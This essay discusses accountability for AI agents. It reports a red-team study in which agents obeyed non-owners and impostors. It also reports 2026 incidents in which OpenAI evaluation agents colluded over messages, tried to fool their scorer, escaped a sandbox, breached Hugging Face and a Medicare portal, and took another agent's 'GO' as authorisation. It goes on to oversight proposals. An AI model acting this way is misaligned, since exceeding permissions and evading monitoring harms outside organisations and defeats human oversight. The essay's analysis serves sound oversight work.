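Even if everyone at the company agrees on who is in charge of an agent, the agent may take instructions from someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents running on OpenClaw. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server. They could run commands freely and change their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, who set it up, controlled its environment and could change or withdraw its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

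Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five others in which an attack did not work as planned. One case directly tested whether the agents would run commands, move files and disclose information from emails for people who were not their owners. The agents did most of what they were asked, even when a request had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner, but they refused some requests that looked openly suspicious. One agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking.

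The agents were also inconsistent. When a researcher asked each of two agents with the same owner and the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The one that refused later warned the other, which replied that it would stop accepting such requests from her.

Some agents could not reliably identify their owner. One recognised an impostor using the owner's name, but the same trick worked in a new conversation, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. It then followed instructions to delete its own files and give the impostor administrative access.

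The agent did obey its owner when he gave it instructions, but it also obeyed other people. In another case, a researcher kept pressing an agent until it agreed to leave the chat server. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to the agent and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and it immediately agreed to stay.

Shapira and colleagues think that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so a stranger can add a line that contradicts the one naming the owner. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. This explanation fits the cases, but the researchers did not test it against alternatives.

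The owner is answerable even if the agent doesn't obey him. Anyone could still ask why he gave it such wide access and let strangers talk to it. But his power to prevent harm depended on the agent obeying him. If Harbour made Ravi responsible for an agent that obeyed anyone who emailed it, Ravi would have much less control than his job description suggested. He could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for instructions he never gave or saw.

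Attributing the agent's actions could also become harder. Suppose a stranger persuades the hospital's agent to order 4,000 vials of insulin. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, the hospital would normally count as the user, but here the stranger gave the instruction and may have been the one who benefited. A court would have to decide which had the stronger link to the order.

IMDA's rule of thumb about permissions limits what a user may give to an agent, which does not quite deal with this problem. These owners were entitled to give their agents access to the email accounts, and strangers then took advantage of that access. A better safeguard would be software that checks each action against the permissions of whoever requested it. The request for the 124 emails would then have failed, however the agent responded.

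Such a check needs a reliable way to identify the person asking. It also has to allow for agents whose job is to deal with strangers. The shop's refund agent must act on requests from customers, but the software could let customers get refunds only for orders they placed.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

The researchers were trying to cause failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the eleven main cases out of sixteen do not show that agents fail 69 per cent of the time. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner without success before one found a way. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious weaknesses exist, for which a single example is enough. They were not trying to estimate how common those weaknesses are. They report that the agents complied with "most" requests from people who were not their owners, but they do not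 give a total from which to calculate a percentage.

The agents also had more freedom than IMDA would advise, and ran on early software with many faults, which the team upgraded partway through the study. The study had no comparison group with stricter permissions, so it can't show how many of the failures such controls would have prevented. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between models, because the four agents using Kimi K2.5 and the two using Claude Opus 4.6 were on different chat servers and did not all face the same attacks.

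To measure its agent's failure rate, a company has to send the agent many requests from accounts with and without the necessary authority, and count how often it responds correctly. On 14 October IMDA announced a starter kit for testing agents. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reported that the kit tests whether an agent stayed within its permissions and whether its safeguards worked.

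If Harbour sends its agent 300 independent requests from people without authority and the agent refuses them all, Harbour can be about 95 per cent confident that the agent would obey fewer than one in 100 such requests. If the agent receives 1,000 of them a month, it might still obey as many as ten. The estimate holds only for requests like the ones in the test, and a determined stranger would try others.

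## The agent intrusions of 2026 and who answered for them

A company that tests an agent also has to answer for what the agent does during the test. In mid-2026, several agents under test entered outside organisations' computer systems, which no one had authorised them to do. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. In July a group of other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.

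OpenAI developed, deployed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there was no doubt which organisation had to answer for the attack. It is much harder to tell which people inside OpenAI were responsible.

### What the agents had permission to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use, because it wanted to measure everything the agents could do. The agents had permission to attack practice software in a sealed-off environment, but not to use the internet or communicate with one another.

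Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They tried to fool the program that scored the test, and seem to have entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for clues about how the scoring program worked.

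Agents often noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused for this reason but carried on after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused called this message an authorisation, although no human had given one. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, often obeying people who had no authority over them.

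### Who was watching

OpenAI's technical report on the incident does not name anyone whose job was to watch these runs. It mentions an internal team, on-call staff and incident responders without naming any of them. OpenAI had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these evaluations.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or one every six or seven seconds, which is too fast for a person to have monitored them by reading. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after learning what the agents had done.

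Even without the software, people at OpenAI noticed parts of what was happening.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
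| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face | It stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face; it told the public on 21 July |

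Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement and at first did not realise that its own agents had carried it out.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June, which is the nearest thing to an overseer's decision in OpenAI's account. Whoever gave that advice would be easy to blame, since they were the human closest to the agents, as Vasquez was in Tempe. But by 7 July, one team had seen agents using the internet without permission, and the responders of 27 June had found them passing messages. The leaders in charge of the July response either did not know about the messages or did not grasp their significance. OpenAI had not made sure that the people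 who knew about these problems talked to the people who could keep the tests switched off.

Nobody outside the company has publicly examined these decisions in detail. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), and its own investigation process was outside their remit. They could establish a lot about what the agents did that week, but much less about why staff had let the agents continue.

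OpenAI answered publicly as a company, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and listing only "OpenAI" as the author. In July, before OpenAI published its technical report, Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, had objected that talk of "rogue" models drew attention away from what OpenAI had done. The National (2026) quotes her as saying she would have expected someone to go to prison. The technical report gives her objection some support. Although no human ordered the attack, humans chose to run the test without the usual safeguards or monitoring, and to restart it two days after finding a serious breach of their own systems.

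### Whether OpenAI could have expected it

In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents faced impossible tasks and influenced one another through messages. This may fairly describe how this particular attack came about. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate as they did, or which unknown weaknesses they would find in the software.

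The general kind of harm was much easier to foresee. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had published work on agents that cheat to get a higher score, including one in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. OpenAI also knew the test was hard, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. And it had prepared for agents that tried to get out, much as Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, by designing the sealed-off environment partly to prevent unauthorised network activity.

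The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The count appeared after the attack, so it doesn't show how many of these incidents OpenAI could have known about in July. OpenAI's own records are better evidence, and Axios concluded from them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

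The case against OpenAI gets stronger with each date in the table. In early May, a critic could have said only that agents sometimes cheat and that no barrier is perfect, and neither point suggests a specific precaution. By 7 July, the company had evidence that agents in this kind of test had reached the internet, exchanged messages and taken over an internal service. An obvious precaution was to keep the tests off until someone could explain the messages and monitor the agents' reasoning.

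OpenAI could reply that it did take precautions. It fixed the weakness it had found, removed the shared credentials that the agents had misused and restricted what they could request. It also had a good reason to run such tests, because it uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. But these measures addressed the last break-in, and the agents found another way out within about a day. Whoever approved the restart may not have known about the earlier internet access. If so, they resemble the operator who never asked for her refund agent's error rate, and their blame depends on whether it was their job to ask.

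### The test that Irregular ran

OpenAI gave a different explanation for the attack on the real website. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Irregular had meant to isolate the test from the internet but misconfigured the environment. The test included a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

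Irregular was the operator here and OpenAI was the developer. The model had permission to attack the target with that name, so it came closer to following its instructions than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI's account is right, most of the fault lies with the people who set up the test. They could probably have protected the site either by checking that the environment had no connection to the internet or by giving the target a name ending in ".test" or ".example". Internet standards reserve these endings, so nobody can register a public website under them.

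"Misconfiguration" is still an incomplete answer. OpenAI chose Irregular as a partner and let it test a model that could break into real websites. OpenAI can be asked what proof of isolation it required beforehand, and whether anyone at either company was watching the test. The statement that Willison quotes covers neither point, and it comes from OpenAI, which benefits if people blame Irregular.

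A contract could divide the work clearly. For example, it might require Irregular to prove before each run that the environment is isolated, and OpenAI to withhold the model until it has seen the proof. The contract should also specify who may stop the run and who must tell the owner of any real site the model attacks. Otherwise, each company could assume that the other would tell the owner.

OpenAI can't use this explanation for Hugging Face, because it set up that environment itself and says that it had tested it.

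### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Medicare breach involved another internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters a Medicare statistics portal (it is already early on 19 June in Australia) |
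| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
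| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary committee |

In the email, OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

About 83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least 29. The two periods concern different duties.

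OpenAI had a duty to prevent the breach. Its best excuse is that few people would expect an agent researching medical spending to break into a government portal. Matthias's argument applies fairly well to the breach, although a team at OpenAI had already seen another agent misuse the internet in late May.

OpenAI also had a duty to detect what its agents had done. It found this breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search old runs, which suggests that nobody was watching this run closely enough to notice. Services Australia was in a worse position to find out. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. When only one party has the records, that party must have the duty to search them.

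OpenAI had a duty to report the breach. Its security team knew what had happened by 12 August and could have sent an email, so the agent's unpredictability does not excuse the 29-day delay. The delay also created a new risk, because the portal stayed online with the weakness for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, and someone with worse intentions could have found it in that time.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. Although waiting for facts can sensibly spare the recipient a mistaken warning, OpenAI could have sent the agency two sentences in August saying which portal to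 check and for which date, then followed up with details.

OpenAI had also said in September that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That was a fair point about borderline cases, such as an agent that cheats on a test without affecting anyone outside. It is much less convincing for a break-in, because a company can tell without an industry standard that the computer's owner would want to know.

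The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took the portal offline more than five days after the email arrived, and informed the Prime Minister's office after nine days. A duty to report works better if the recipient assigns someone to read reports straight away.

Of these cases, Kwon's appearance is the clearest example of accountability as Johnson described it. He apologised in person, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. It had already told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This suggests OpenAI had become better at detecting and reporting intrusions, but it had evidently not prevented them all.

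OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. It is reviewing tests going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic, whose agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, told the committee that it had found no such cases involving Australian government systems.

### Inquiries and possible claims

Australia ran two inquiries, one by the parliamentary committee and the other a rapid review by government departments and agencies. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that ministers planned a dedicated regulator with power to impose significant penalties.

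Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes recommendations that the government consider making companies report incidents within a fixed time and explore protection for those who report them. Another recommendation is that the government consider a criminal offence for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, so none of this was law at the end of 2026.

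The proposed offence would not require proof that anyone knew what the agent was about to do. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But the wording covers the developer, so in a case like Irregular's it would apply to OpenAI and might not apply to the firm that had connected the test to the internet. A separate offence for operators would cover such firms.

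OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the June breach. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws.

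In the United States, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters because the main federal law on computer crime applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In some sense the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to.

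A claimant seeking compensation would not need to prove such an intention. If Hugging Face sued in California for the cost of its response, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had autonomously caused the harm. The court would probably focus on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and the events of 27 June and 5 July would be important evidence. Services Australia would have less to claim for. It rated the impact as low, although it still had to investigate the breach and take the portal offline.

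### Who can stop a run now

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and it can page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

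A responder to a severe alert now needs a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. It would serve the same purpose as the British rule that a car must deal safely with a demand that its user has missed.

OpenAI has also said that it will clarify who decides to pause a run, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. Its technical report assigns most of this work to teams, such as safety and security, without naming individual posts. If OpenAI names only teams, an investigator may again learn which group resumed a test but not who agreed to it. OpenAI also set up an Australian task force, which The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on the day of the company's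 apology.

The new time limits work better against some attacks than others. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands in one part of the system to controlling several large parts of it, so staff who paused the run within an hour could have prevented most of the damage. The Medicare breach seems to have taken about an hour at most. A responder who used all the time allowed might not have stopped that agent before it read the files, but she could have told Services Australia the same day.

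## A proposal to hold people answerable for the rules they give an agent

Alarms and stop buttons help only if a person can act before the agent has finished, and an agent needs about a second to send an email. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux published in September 2026, proposes that people do much of their oversight earlier, by writing down what the agent should do and care about before it starts work. Whoever writes these rules must then answer for harm the agent does within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. (Kiener also proposed that an officer could take responsibility after a strike.)

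### A research leader and her correspondence

The main example is a woman, here called Clara, who leads a research group. Her agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators. If she had to approve each one, she would gain little from the agent.

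Baum and colleagues worry most about patterns of decisions that each seem reasonable. For example, the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students, whom Clara has a duty to supervise. Or it forwards an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who asked for it, which may be reasonable once, but half a dozen such emails spread confidential work much further than she would allow.

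Clara's rules would cover four things:

- purposes, such as answering routine letters and arranging supervision;
- limits, such as which files the agent may send and to whom;
- considerations to weigh when no specific rule settles the matter, such as confidentiality and the group's reputation;
- triggers for asking her, such as an unfamiliar recipient or a sudden rise in declined meetings.

Many of the rules come with Clara's job, including the university's confidentiality policy and her funder's conditions. They can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. They also have exceptions. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. So Clara has to record the reasons behind her rules in a form that allows for exceptions.

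After the agent has worked for a while, Clara reads the record of what it did and revises the rules. She may discover that she never told it to favour students because this seemed too obvious to write down. Managers already delegate roughly this way, by setting goals and checking results. But a human secretary has learned much about universities from working in one, and can talk through a doubtful case. Clara cannot rely on an agent for either, so she has to write down more.

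### Tracking and tracing

The proposal builds on a theory of meaningful human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The theory has two conditions, tracing and tracking. Tracing, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also favour, requires a human who can properly be responsible for the system. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.

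Suppose the agent refuses to send anyone the group's new manuscript. Clara then publishes it and tells the agent that it is no longer confidential. If the agent still refuses, it was never tracking her reason for secrecy, and its earlier refusal only happened to match her wishes.

A system can track immediate reasons and miss longer-term ones. A self-driving car may brake and change lanes perfectly but ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Clara's agent had a good reason for each meeting it declined, but it did not respond to her commitment to her students. Her rules are meant to make it respond to that commitment.

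Rules achieve this only if something makes the agent follow them. Developers can train the model to respond to such reasons, build limits into how the agent makes decisions, or add outside controls, such as software that passes doubtful cases to a person. Clara must also be able to read the record and change the rules. A million machine-readable justifications would be useless to her, as would a revision that took effect only after her next review.

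### From a duty to an answer

The argument for holding Clara answerable runs roughly as follows.

1. A role gives a person a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring patients during operations.
2. The rules that Clara writes for her agent set out what her role requires her to protect.
3. When she works through an agent, guarding against these harms consists in writing and maintaining the rules. Her role requires nothing further of her.
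4. So by writing and maintaining them she is fulfilling her duty.
5. What a person must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand.
6. So if her agent does harm of that kind, she must answer for it, whether or not she was at fault.

The fifth step is a principle of the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. The argument also relies on what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, because Duff's principle alone does not establish that she must answer even when she is not at fault. Strict moral answerability, like strict liability, doesn't depend on fault, but the person owes an explanation rather than a penalty and can still escape blame by showing that she took care.

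Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, says that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents may ask the driver what happened and what care he took. A short answer may be enough, such as that he did his best and could not have prevented it. But it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him.

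Kiener explains this with Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it favours. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason not to hit the child, and after the accident, answering the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

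Kiener's account explains why the parents can ask the driver for a justification that they cannot ask of a passer-by who saw the accident. A critic might say that the driver owes the parents only ordinary decency, but the passer-by owes them that too, so decency cannot explain the difference.

It also matters who is asking. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats responsibility as a relationship in which a person or body holds someone responsible within a social practice. In Clara's case, a neglected student may demand an answer, and so may a collaborator whose manuscript the agent sent to the wrong person. Clara might justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the agent didn't do it, or apologise. The student still has the right to ask even if Clara cannot reconstruct why the agent declined the meeting.

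### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement. One sign of this is that it makes sense for her, looking back, to change how she makes decisions. The lorry driver has nothing to change, so Shoemaker concludes he is not answerable. Shoemaker also argues that to be answerable, a person must have had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity.

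Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply from *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). He accepts that a person needs an opportunity to respond to a reason, but says it can come earlier. A driver who has his brakes serviced is already responding to the reason not to hit anyone. Clara could not have foreseen one particular email, but she had a chance to guard against misdirected manuscripts every time she revised her rules.

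The reply works well for foreseeable kinds of harm, but it proves a little less than Kiener needs. Clara's earlier chance to take precautions makes it fair to ask her about them. Shoemaker could accept this and still deny that she is answerable for the harm itself. The difference is small in practice, because the injured person will mostly want to know what care she took. But it matters once Clara has shown that her care was excellent, because if she is answerable for the harm as well, she may still owe an acknowledgement or an apology. The lorry driver's case supports that conclusion better than her earlier chance to take precautions does.

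Whether the proposal makes someone answerable also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Suppose Clara's agent and an agent run by a group at another university keep thanking each other for their messages until they overload that university's mail server. If Clara's duties cover only her students, her collaborators and confidential work, the proposal doesn't make her answerable for this. If they cover any harm her agent does by email, she is answerable, but a duty that broad gives her little idea of which precautions to take. The proposal therefore leaves a gap for harms that nobody's role clearly includes.

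### The misdirected manuscript

Suppose Clara's agent sends a stranger an unpublished manuscript by her collaborator Ines, and the stranger posts the main result online. What Clara must answer for depends on how this happened.

In the first case, Clara's rules were sound. The agent could send drafts only to an approved list of addresses, which she had checked a month earlier. One belonged to a co-author who then changed jobs, and his old university gave the address to a new employee. The agent followed Clara's rules exactly. She still owes Ines an explanation, and she can give a good one by showing Ines the list and the record, so she is answerable but not to blame. On many older accounts of responsibility, nobody would be responsible.

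In the second case, Clara was careless. She had told the agent only to share drafts "when useful", or had not opened the record for two months although it showed two near misses. She is at fault, and she is to blame unless she has a good excuse, for instance that nobody could reasonably have expected her to notice what her rules left out.

In the third case, she told the agent to ask before sending any draft outside the group, and she checked its work regularly. The software either dropped this rule when it shortened her instructions, or kept the rule and sent the draft anyway. The provider must answer for the failure, because it designed the system that didn't follow sound rules.

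In the third case, Clara has more to answer for if she knows that such failures are common. Baum and colleagues cite the live test in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and they doubt that current systems meet their requirements. They think people should postpone using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it. Clara's agent is probably not high-risk in the legal sense. But if she knew that agents often ignore their instructions and still gave hers access to every manuscript, she was careless in a different way, and she could not leave all the explaining to the provider.

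Baum and colleagues think she and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. They say the first and third cases can apply together, but this is not quite right, because they define the first as one in which oversight worked properly and the third as one in which the system failed. Their conclusion still follows from Kiener's general condition if both parties contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it.

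Kiener gives the example of Carol, an engineer, and Dan, a car owner. Carol's software speeds up the car when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener argues that each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, so Carol and Dan each owe the victims a full explanation.

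This is convincing for explanations, because only the provider can say why its software dropped an instruction, and only Clara can say why she gave the agent the manuscript. It would not work for compensation. If Ines lost a €10,000 contract, she should not collect the full amount from each of them.

It also gives Ines many people to question. After a car crash, Kiener would include engineers, testers, regulators, designers and consultants, even if each contributed very little. He accepts that those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to ask them first, but Ines may not know who they are. It would be simpler if Clara had to reply first and then get the provider's explanation for Ines.

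### Whether good rules are enough

Under the third premise, Clara's role requires nothing beyond writing and maintaining her rules. Baum and colleagues qualify this premise. Clara must make a real effort at the task, and if nobody can properly oversee an agent, she has a duty not to use it. The provider and the university also keep their own duties.

Even with these qualifications, the premise seems false. Suppose that at 10.04 Clara happens to see Ines's manuscript waiting to go to the stranger. She ought to cancel the email, whatever her rules say. If she sees it only at 10.06, after it has gone, she ought to warn Ines and ask the stranger to delete it. If she spent the afternoon improving her rules instead, she would be neglecting her duty to protect the manuscript. OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach was a similar failure to warn promptly.

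Approvals raise a similar problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that when agents take irreversible actions, people need ways to intervene in real time, such as confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. Clara's rules can tell the agent when to ask her, but if she approves a request without looking at the address, she has failed in her duty even though her rules were excellent.

The premise is useful in that it protects Clara from the complaint that she should have watched every email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* repeats a warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", which is much the same as Elish's moral crumple zone. Counting cancelling, warning and approving as part of "maintaining" the rules could also rescue the premise, but would reduce it to the true but unhelpful claim that Clara must do whatever guarding against harm requires.

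The conclusion holds without the premise, because Kiener's condition requires only that a person contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Baum and colleagues want to judge Clara mainly by whether her rules, inspections and revisions were good enough for her role, but an investigator should also ask what she did when she saw the email.

### Paperwork, time and luck

Written rules and inspection records can give a false impression of control. Clara could copy her rules from a template and tick a box every Friday. Baum and colleagues say their approach makes this pretence easier to detect but cannot prevent it. Her university could check for this by changing a rule to see whether the agent behaves differently, or by planting a breach in the record to see whether she notices.

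Clara doesn't have time to inspect everything the agent does. If it handles 40 items an hour for 40 hours a week, she has 1,600 to inspect. If she has two hours to spare and each item takes two minutes, she can read 60. Suppose the agent forwarded manuscripts in six of the 1,600. If she picks her 60 at random, she has about a one in five chance of seeing any of the six. A list of every attachment the agent sent would show her all six on one page.

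Baum and colleagues accept that a person without support will fail at this task even if the system is well designed. They want institutions to treat the time it takes as necessary and to provide suitable tools. They acknowledge that an employer or a funder may dictate some of the rules, so Clara has to answer for rules she did not choose. The people her agent affects may need help too. A student, for example, can hardly challenge a pattern of declined meetings without a recognised right to ask about it.

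Under the proposal, luck still determines who has something to explain. Two research leaders might write equally careful rules, but only one has a co-author whose old address now belongs to someone else. That leader will have to face an angry collaborator, though bad luck of this kind does not make her blameworthy.

Although the proposal identifies people against whom Ines could bring a claim, it also leaves open whether they must compensate her, and how much. It covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents, not an institution, several people who share the supervision, or agents that negotiate with one another. That excludes the situations where it is hardest to find someone who can answer, including the attack on Hugging Face.

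### A theorem about groups of humans and agents

In *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga claim to prove that once the agents in such groups are autonomous enough, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among individuals.

In the theorem, a group is a network with an arrow from one member to another if the first influences the second. The theorem concerns loops that include at least one human and one artificial agent. Clara and her agent form a loop of two if she responds to what it does and it adapts to her reactions as it works.

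For each type of outcome, every member of the network receives a share of the responsibility. The shares have to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only members whose actions affect the outcome have a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

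The model also measures two kinds of autonomy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The agent's score is the product of the two. Let *A* be the lowest score of any agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof has four main steps.

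1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so nobody else can have a share in them.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, so no share can exceed 1 − *A*.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. If Clara's agent scored 0.9 for its actions and 0.8 for its beliefs, *A* would be 0.72. She and the agent could each bear at most 28 per cent of the responsibility, and at least 44 per cent would belong to nobody. According to the theorem, audits and oversight boards cannot remove this remainder without reducing the agent's autonomy.

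The result does not apply without a loop, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore suggest that agents not adapt to their reviewers' reactions within the same decision period. Clara could follow this advice by revising her rules between the agent's working sessions.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and a part that is independent. It assumes that the effects travelling round a loop settle into a stable result, and that members have some ability to foresee an outcome if, and only if, they can affect it. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions to the threshold. They acknowledge that this checks whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether it describes real systems.

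### Where the proof goes wrong

The second step is doubtful. The operator of the shop's refund agent could be almost certain that it would make at least one error in the year, however independently it chose each refund. Yet if the agent's score was 0.72, the theorem would limit her foresight to 0.28. The proof derives a limit on how much a person's information can improve her prediction, then uses it as a limit on the probability itself.

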